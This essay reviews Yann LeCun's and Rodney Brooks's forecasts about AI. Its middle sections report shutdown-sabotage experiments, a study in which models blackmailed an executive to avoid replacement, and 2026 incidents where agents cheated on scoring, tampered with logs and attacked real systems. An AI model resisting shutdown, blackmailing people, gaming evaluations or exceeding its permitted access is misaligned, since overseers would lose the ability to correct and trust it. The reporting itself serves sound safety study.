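The survey respondents were anonymous and mostly gave no reasons, but Yann LeCun has argued the sceptical case under his own name for more than a decade. He helped invent the kind of neural network used to recognise images, ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In April 2017 he said that human-level AI was decades away and that no secretive company would build it within five years. He also said many times that machines would have no drive to preserve themselves or gain power unless people built one in.

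### The five-year claim

LeCun made the forecast on 5 April 2017, in a speech to a start-up programme at New York University. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported LeCun's view that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence. In OODA Loop's longer quotation, LeCun said nobody had to worry about "some secretive company coming up with a solution in five years", and added, "It's not happening."

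The five years ended in April 2022. By then OpenAI had GPT-3 and the first InstructGPT models, and programs could write short pieces of code, but no company had anything close to human-level AI, so LeCun was right. ChatGPT came out seven months later, and he would still have been right if it had come out before the deadline.

It was a fairly safe forecast, though. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 on average, so less than that by 2022. If "it's not happening" means 0%, LeCun gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who said 5% gets 0.0025. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who were worried about AI, also expected human-level AI later than most researchers did. Being right about 2022 is therefore weak evidence that LeCun understood the subject better than they did.

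"Decades" must mean at least two, so the timeline half of LeCun's claim cannot be confirmed before 2037. It will be wrong if Dwarkesh Patel is right about 2030, but correct if full automation arrives in 2040, Ege Erdil's median date.

The forecast looks worse if listeners took it to mean that no company would surprise them soon, as they probably did. In a 2016 question session on Quora, LeCun said that nobody could do leading-edge research in secret and that Apple's secrecy kept it from competing (City AM, *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available to the public, without publishing its size, training data or training method. A secretive company was more likely to pull ahead than LeCun suggested.

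He made another five-year forecast in December 2023, saying that human-level AI was "clearly not" coming in that time, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. The forecast runs to December 2028 and is much bolder than the first, because informed people now disagree about whether AI will match the best researchers before then.

### Language models and the brick wall

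LeCun always thought human-level AI was possible. In February 2014 he told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". But he compared AI research to driving in thick fog, where what seems like an open highway turns out to be a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said several earlier methods had seemed promising and then hit such a wall, and that deep learning might too.

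He also doubted the "singularity", the idea that progress will accelerate until it becomes practically unlimited. He argued that growth that looks exponential may follow an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. He is right mathematically that the two can look alike. A standard S-shaped curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the curve is only 1% below the exponential, and no realistic measurement would tell the two apart. But for the same reason, nobody can tell from the early part of the curve how high the ceiling is, and it may be far above human ability.

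According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun thought the excitement about language models after ChatGPT was a misdirected fad that would soon hit another dead end. Brown University (2026) quotes him in April calling the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants systems that learn from video, audio and other data as well as text, and that use this data to build a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action. A system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to work on this, so he now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in being right.

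The word "soon" has aged badly. Since that interview, systems built on language models have solved famous problems in mathematics and taken over part of the research at a leading AI company. LeCun acknowledged some of this in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to Park Ji-eun's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because AI research is largely mathematics and software. If language models are good at both, they may help to find whatever ingredient they lack.

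His broader claim about method is still open, and robots are the best evidence for it. Nobody has shown a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, as one would expect if text teaches too little about the physical world. In 2023 LeCun expected AI with the intelligence of a dog or a cat to come before human-like AI. Instead, programs have started proving theorems while robots still struggle with things cats do easily. He could take this as proof of how lopsided language models are, while his critics could take it as proof that intelligence doesn't have to arrive in the order in which animals evolved it.

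A prediction about "language models" is hard to score unless someone settles in advance how much a company can add to one before it counts as something else. Companies now train their models by reinforcement learning, have them reason at length and connect them to other software. If a descendant of these systems reaches human level, LeCun could reasonably say that it was no longer just a language model.

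### The remark that the headlines left out

LeCun was less dismissive of safety work than his reputation suggests. In early 2015 he was one of several researchers who answered questions for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. The headline makes the researchers sound more dismissive than LeCun was. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex that May, quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun gave the example of bioethics panels, which scientists set up before genetic engineering was widely used, and added that there was "quite a bit of time".

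Marginal Revolution left this out of its collection of sceptics the same month. It printed a different remark, in which LeCun said that most people who asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists, but did not answer the question.

Alexander argued that the sceptics and the worriers wanted nearly the same thing. Both said that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic, and they differed mainly in which point they stressed. This fits LeCun's remark well but fits Ng much less well, since Ng thought nobody could do anything productive yet. LeCun's 2015 advice has aged better than most of what he said about AI risk, because some of the people who started early produced the methods that companies later used to train chatbots.

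LeCun later put less weight on preparation. After ChatGPT's release, he told the BBC that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it", according to Verdict. That works only if people can tell a system is unsafe before they finish it, and if every company able to build it then decides not to.

### "It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead"

In the Quora session, LeCun said that the will to dominate was a human trait that only some people had. He said machines would be violent or jealous only if people explicitly made them that way. He admitted that AI could conceivably threaten humanity, but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

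LeCun had made a similar argument on Facebook in February 2016, in a post he labelled as not entirely serious. He wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. If somebody built a malevolent AI, he argued, others could build a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. With equal computing power, the specialised AI would win because the malevolent one would have to use some of its computing power to take over the world.

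In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) agreed with LeCun's post that any danger was at least a few decades away, and pointed out that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. But Muehlhauser objected to the word "malevolent", since the worry was about instrumental goals.

Stuart Russell put this more bluntly in a 2017 interview with *Vanity Fair*. He called LeCun's claim that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves "simply and mathematically false". A robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and the same holds for any other goal.

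A journalist from Axios raised the same point with LeCun at the New York event in April 2017, using the example of a trading program that maximises its returns by buying up food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, LeCun replied that society already has rules and checks to stop companies from doing terrible things for profit, and would have them for AI too. He said that making AI reliable would take time, as building airplanes that don't crash had. He argued here that people would restrain the program, not that it would lack a motive, so this defence differs from the one he gave on Quora and depends on how good the restraints are.

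### The Facebook debate of 2019

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument in full in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They defined intelligence as the ability to learn and apply skills in pursuit of a goal, and said that it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so, they argued, do not need one. They also wrote that intelligence and dominance are only loosely linked, even among intelligent animals. Orangutans, for example, live mostly alone, and the females do not try to dominate one another.

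LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces much of the exchange.

Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 5% chance of switching the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button would be the best plan even if the chance were one in a million, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to choose it.

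LeCun said that he understood this perfectly well but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them foolish objectives without safeguards. He gave several reasons not to worry:

- The robot has no reason to keep running once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers can put safeguards into the objective, and can add new ones when they see bad behaviour.
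- Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses.
- A second machine designed only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power.

The second point does solve the toy problem. If the designers subtract 1 for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 0 and the robot leaves the person alone. Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot because they may retaliate. If retaliation gives the attack a 10% chance of failing, pressing the button is worth 0.9, which is less than 0.95.

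A penalty covers only what the designers thought of. A robot penalized for disabling people might still lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch. Zador described a similar case when he wrote that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

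LeCun's first point has a similar limit. It holds for fetching one cup of coffee, but many useful jobs have no natural end. A program that manages an investment fund or guards a network always needs to be running tomorrow to keep doing its job.

They also disagreed about a real case. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once it saw the side effects. To him this was normal engineering, in which people correct objectives as problems appear. Russell thought it proved his point, because a leading company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both readings are reasonable, since people did fix the problem, but only after it had affected a large part of the world.

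Bengio, who later became far more worried, suggested that the two sides might disagree because LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1% means everyone dies, that is about 8 million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much work the problem deserves. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react, which is a good objection to relying on fixing problems after they appear.

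The arguments in the debate imply some tests, though nobody proposed one. LeCun wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained each one in advance, and it then did its task without regard to the objective. Until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous system, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". If autonomous systems began to find harmful strategies of their own in the real world, that should therefore count as evidence against him, especially if simple safeguards failed to stop them. Showing a threat to humanity would take stronger evidence. He wrote that the real disagreement was probably about whether people might accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective they could not change.

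Observations could show that Russell's toy problem doesn't matter much in practice, though they can't refute it, because it is arithmetic. If capable systems with ordinary tasks reliably let people switch them off, without special training or instructions to do so, LeCun was right to be relaxed.

### Experiments on shutdown

By 2025 researchers could test this directly. Palisade Research, a small nonprofit, gave language models easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model saw a notice that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. Palisade instructed the models to allow this. In 100 runs each, OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown and carried on 12 times, its o3 seven times and its o4-mini once. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. When Palisade removed the instruction to allow the shutdown,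 Claude sabotaged it three times and Gemini nine times.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade extended this work. In some versions of the test, models sabotaged the shutdown up to 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they told the model to allow the shutdown and whether they suggested its survival was at stake.

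Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation for models' resistance to shutdown in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and seemed to treat the first as more important. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

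This result supports both sides of the 2019 debate. It is good evidence against a survival instinct, and it shows that one clear sentence can sometimes be enough to prevent resistance to shutdown, as LeCun expected. But a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its task also fits Russell's example, in which a robot with no survival instinct resists being switched off because it then couldn't deliver the coffee.

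Simple instructions worked less well in another experiment. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was planning to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use private information as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% in the version they tested. LeCun had written that such behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". An instruction in a prompt is weaker than a change to the objective that a model trains on, so this result does not refute him, but 37% is still a high rate after explicit instructions against blackmail.

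The scenario was artificial. It included a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left few options besides blackmail, so a model might reasonably have concluded that it was in fiction or a test. To check this, the researchers looked at what Claude wrote. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. So a belief that it was playing a part does not explain the behaviour, although what a model writes about its beliefs is not always reliable.

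People also exaggerate such experiments when they retell them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) re-examines a famous case in which GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, and lied that it was visually impaired. The researchers had told it to use the hiring site, given it an account and a false identity, passed on its messages, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did invent the lie. Quanta's explanation is that chatbots produce plausible text, and that their training data contain many accounts of blind people who struggle with CAPTCHAs.

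That explanation points to a gap in LeCun's argument. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but they learn from text written by people who did. That text has many characters who lie, scheme and fight to stay alive, including robots that refuse to let anyone switch them off. A model may pick up such behaviour without an engineer building it in and without working out that survival is useful. Neither LeCun nor Russell considered this possibility in the 2019 debate. Nobody has established how much of the behaviour in these experiments comes from imitation and how much from pursuit of the task, but LeCun's claim that people would have to build it in on purpose looks wrong in either case.

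### What the agents did in 2026

Unlike the experiments, which put now-old models in invented settings, the incidents of 2026 happened on real computers. The largest was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by Greenblatt and two METR researchers, which found that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

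Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million turned up no more.

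In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces every case to a mistake by an outside testing partner that left the models connected. Anthropic still concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that this conclusion contradicts Anthropic's explanation in July.

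### LeCun's answer

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents did not worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes that should have contained them "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable".

The reports support what LeCun said about sandboxes. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs, and Anthropic's models were never properly isolated. People who are much more worried than LeCun agree with him on this. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who said the laboratories' poor grasp of security was one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

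However, a leaky sandbox cannot explain the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, because the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. The model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

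A sandbox is also only a partial solution because people want agents to work outside one. An agent that books travel or repairs a company's software needs access to real systems, so it has to behave well on its own or somebody has to watch it.

The claim that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" is closest to true for Anthropic's four cases, where the company had asked for hacking and said that the targets were simulated. It is much less true of OpenAI's cases, where the company had asked its agents to complete hacking tasks but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face or interfere with the scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the METR report, quotes one agent that refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. That agent evidently understood that the task did not justify the attack.

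But if LeCun is right that the agents only followed their instructions to the end, then they did what people had asked for rather than what people wanted. Muehlhauser and Russell described this same danger to him in 2016 and 2017, so it is odd to offer the agents' behavior as a reason for having no concerns.

LeCun's reliance on human competence has aged badly too. In 2016 he argued that a disaster would need many stupid mistakes by people with no regard for safety. Ten years later, he says that two of the leading AI companies, both of which employ many people to work on safety, made stupid mistakes. These did not cause a disaster, which would probably take more of them, but they make it harder to assume that clever people will remember to build in safeguards.

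LeCun has a better case on other points. The incident reports do not describe an agent that tried to avoid being switched off or suggest that any agent wanted to rule over people. The incidents do confirm the general argument that a system will take harmful steps if they help with its task. The only evidence of self-preservation comes from experiments, and it is mixed.

The incidents also don't settle whether one AI can stop another. In Anthropic's case, noze writes that the model's own reasoning persuaded a monitor. But LeCun had in mind a stronger check, a machine built only to defeat the first one. Nobody was running such a machine, as far as these reports show.

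In Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity. The second claim is probably true, but Bostrom and Russell were worried about later systems. LeCun answers that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly. He also disagrees with Ng, who thinks AI companies warn of extinction to get publicity and influence over regulation. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and thinks that Anthropic's Dario Amodei sincerely believes them and is "deluded".

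LeCun also said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He has made comparisons with aircraft since at least 2017, and they deserve to be taken seriously. Flying became safe partly because independent investigators with legal powers examined crashes and published what they found. According to a copy of METR's report on beSpacific (2026), its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. A LessWrong reader complained that OpenAI's terms were very restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks, wide access to transcripts and permission to hear confidential information from employees, but this agreement is also voluntary.

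## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

LeCun dated only a few of his forecasts, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks published 43 predictions in a single day, tied each to a year, and has graded them publicly every January since. Brooks ran a robotics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He joined the argument about AI risk on 11 November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk's remark about an "existential threat", with an essay still available on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

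### Labels without understanding

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had recently produced programs that could pick out pictures of cats. Brooks argued that such a program had learned a label without knowing what a cat is, or that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. He said it had no goals or intent, and could not explain how it knew something or what would follow if it were wrong. He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot in the world, but even it did not know that houses or people exist, and only circled wherever it detected dirt rattling.

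Brooks wrote that to be dangerous on purpose, an AI would need to understand the world directly, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or tools that could outdo ours. He thought this would most likely take centuries. He wrote that if people were "spectacularly lucky", thirty years of work might produce an AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

Much of what Brooks listed as missing arrived within about ten years, through deep learning. A chatbot can compare cats with salamanders, give reasons for an answer and discuss what would follow if the answer were false, although people still dispute whether this is understanding. AI also didn't need hands to do harm, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through a computer network.

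The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. MIRI agreed that faster computers would not produce intelligence by themselves, but argued that Brooks had misread Bostrom. It said Bostrom was worried about future general-purpose systems, not the image classifiers of 2014, and that his concern did not depend on those systems arriving soon or being malicious. It added that learning general AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI was 250 years away. Stuart Russell first made his statement about badly chosen objectives, which the 2016 survey later put to researchers, in a reply to Brooks and others.

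The best objection came from Kaj Sotala, whose work Brooks had cited. Sotala and Stuart Armstrong had examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950 and found no difference between experts' forecasts and other people's. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, and in the next paragraph told his readers to relax. Sotala answered that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction, a point that also applies to Brooks's own guess of "centuries".

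### Errors in other people's forecasts

Brooks (2017) returned to the subject that September with *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay on errors that he thought made people expect too much too soon. He began with the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. GPS, for example, began as a way to aim bombs and nearly lost its funding several times, but now helps keep the US electrical grid running.

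Another error Brooks described was imagining magic. If Isaac Newton saw an iPhone, Brooks wrote, he could not explain it and so could not guess its limits, such as the need to recharge it. Brooks argued that people who talk about superintelligence are in the same position, and that nobody can refute a claim about a machine with no known limits. This is a fair complaint about some arguments, but it also applies to sceptics, because someone who doesn't know a technology's limits cannot know that they are low.

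Brooks also warned against inferring a machine's general competence from one good performance, as we do with people, and against assuming that exponential growth will continue. The last error he described was expecting new technology to spread quickly once it exists. He wrote that most innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to reach wide use than people inside or outside the field imagine.

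The essay also addressed the argument about objectives that he had missed in 2014. Brooks wrote that a program clever enough to subvert human society for a goal people had given it would also understand that it was causing them problems. This assumes that a system that understands the harm will avoid it. Claude Mythos 5 is evidence against that assumption, because it attacked a real software project even though it could often tell that such an attack was harmful. Brooks added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving a single theorem about them, but horses, unlike AI systems, did not become more capable every few months.

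Brooks argued in 2017 that self-improving AI was far away, pointing out that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. This was a fair description at the time, but a poor guide to how far away self-improving AI was. By 2021 OpenAI's Codex was writing short programs, and by 2026 Claude was leading some of Anthropic's own research.

### Forty-three predictions

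On New Year's Day 2018 Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, set out 18 predictions about cars, 14 about robotics and AI, and 11 about space travel. He used three labels:

- "No earlier than" (NET) a year means that the event will not happen before that year.
- "By" a year means that it will have happened by then.
- "Not in my lifetime" (NIML) means not before 1 January 2050, when Brooks will be 95.

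Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window.

Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already come. He expected a long wait for anything that nobody had shown in a laboratory, and also for anything that existed only as a prototype. Gradual improvements to something already in wide use might come fairly soon, unless people were slow to adopt them. His example of slow adoption was IPv6, a newer addressing system for the internet. Engineers defined it in 1996 because the old system was running out of addresses, and there were no technical obstacles to using it. Yet at the end of 2017 it carried only about 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks admitted that his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010.

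Brooks gave no date for human-level AI. He wrote that researchers were "less than 1% of the way there" and that he had made up the percentage.

The table covers nine of the entries. The verdicts are Brooks's own, from his posts *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), which he published in late July.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | What had happened by mid-2026 | Brooks's verdict |
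|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Waymo's taxis run with remote human help | Has not happened, so correct |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something close in San Francisco | "Hemming and hawing" |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and planned ten for 2026 | Correct, called early |
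| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration | First date correct, others open |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind | Correct, called early |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Correct, second date called early |
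| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models | Correct |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into obvious patterns | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Chatbots talk fluently but have weak long-term memory | Too optimistic |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or a six-year-old's understanding of people | NIML | | Open |

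In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic. His robot forecasts are the most impressive. Researchers in the 2016 survey saw an even chance of a laundry-folding robot by 2021, while Brooks expected no robot that could even find its way around a typical home before 2026. He knew the problem well, since iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The best home robots of 2025 navigated impressively but could not get over a single step. Helping an old person out of bed is harder, because the robot has to support a moving body without hurting it.

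Brooks deserves less credit for his forecast of the "next big thing". ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month before the period he had predicted began. He counts the forecast as correct because language models became the accepted big thing during 2023, but admits that he was lucky with the date and "had no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models). In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a sensation, he still thought the next big thing might combine neural networks and symbolic logic.

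The words "beyond deep learning" are also a problem, because language models are deep neural networks. LeCun had objected to the wording in a comment under Brooks's original list, writing that deep learning was "simply not going away" and suggesting "supervised learning" instead. Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype would move on to a new "poster child". He was right in that sense, but that makes the prediction more about fashion than technology.

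By contrast, Brooks may have been too hard on himself about conversational agents. He wrote in January 2026 that they still needed some memory beyond the current conversation. ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations from 2025, so a generous judge might have called this forecast roughly correct. The entry about a six-year-old's understanding is harder to judge, because Brooks never said how to tell whether a machine has a "real idea" of its own existence. Chatbots already talk about what they are, but he could reply, as he does about their other statements, that they only produce something that sounds right.

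### Taxis with remote helpers

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032, but he did not mark himself wrong. In the same scorecard he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what the companies had promised.

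The difference here is that Waymo's cars get human help. Its remote staff send instructions to cars that get stuck, and it pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they asked for human confirmation so often that replies were slow, and stopped cars blocked junctions.

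Brooks wrote in *predictions scorecard* (2019) that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent this standard later to rescue his forecast. But whether Waymo fails that test is debatable, since by his own account the remote staff give high-level instructions and do not steer. An outside judge could reasonably say that the taxis came about eight years earlier than his forecast allowed.

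The same standard keeps the easier prediction, about taxis with fixed stops, from counting as wrong. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat, before the date Brooks had given. That date was 2022 in the original list and the 2019 scorecard but is 2021 in his 2026 copies, although he writes that he has not changed the text. This looks like a slip and does not affect the verdict.

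The most useful figure would be the number of cars one helper can look after. At a hundred cars per helper, the service has replaced nearly all its drivers, but at two, half the labour remains. Waymo does not say how often its staff step in, though Brooks reports a common belief that it happens every few miles.

### What "no earlier than" leaves out

A NET forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. "NET 2028" for a robot that helps elderly people in and out of bed is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Someone who had written "NET 2019" beside all 43 entries would have been right about nearly all of them a year later, but the forecasts would not have been useful.

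Brooks noticed part of the problem in 2019, when he wrote that he might eventually give a different colour to NET forecasts that had still not come true years after their date. In July 2026, though, he marked the elder-care forecast correct even though he wrote that the real date was "much, much further away".

In 2018, a reader who helped run the forecasting site Metaculus asked under the original list whether the dates meant a 50% chance or some other probability. Brooks answered that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before their NET dates. That makes the forecasts easy to score, but they don't cover what happens after those dates.

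For example, suppose an optimist and a pessimist both ruled out the elder-care robot before 2028, but the optimist gave it a 60% chance by the end of 2030 and the pessimist gave it 5%. Both would have written "NET 2028", and both would be right if no such robot appeared before then. Their disagreement would show only in the percentages, which can be scored. If no such robot exists at the end of 2030, the optimist's Brier score will be 0.6² = 0.36 and the pessimist's 0.05² = 0.0025. If one does exist, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.9025.

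The few entries with a BY date are more informative because they can also turn out wrong if the event happens late. Brooks expected space companies to fly paying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused their flights. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks this forecast is "in grave danger".

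Brooks is also the only judge of his forecasts. Levermore changed two of his verdicts on the 2016 survey after readers objected, but he had less at stake because the forecasts were other people's. Brooks's category for doubtful successes matters most when AI appears to have reached a milestone before his date, which is when a forecaster should not make the final decision. In his favour, he publishes his reasons, so anyone can score the list again. He also sometimes makes it harder for his forecasts to come true. When he judged the forecast about 50 cities, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers, and the forecast still looked likely to hold because Waymo would have had to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027.

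### The car companies' promises

Brooks's dates look much better than those of the people he was arguing with. He has kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and according to Brooks, none of those had come true by January 2026. If the executives had been 90% sure of each, their Brier score would be 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each a 50% chance.

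Brooks chose the promises and applied his own strict standard, so a more lenient judge might pass some of them. But what happened to the companies shows that they generally fell short. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. It suspended the service in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that its Austin taxi service would grow to 500 cars that year, but by November he spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30.

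The executives had to raise money, which gave them a reason to predict ambitious dates. Brooks has a commercial interest too, as his current company sells warehouse robots designed to work alongside people. But a company can make modest promises and keep them. Waymo said it would add two cities in 2025, and it did.

### Capability and deployment

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that people go wrong by confusing capability with deployment. A car that drives itself once shows a capability, while deployment means that thousands of such cars carry passengers every day and somebody makes money from it. He estimated that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, with hardware taking longer. He also estimated that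 a technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy.

Driverless cars fit this pattern. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks's 2018 method worked well for such technologies because the obstacles were visible in advance. Companies had to make the sensors cheaper, build the vehicles, satisfy regulators and deal with angry residents, all of which took time. People also called Brooks a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, but in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because he overlooked the same gap between a working demonstration and wide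 use.

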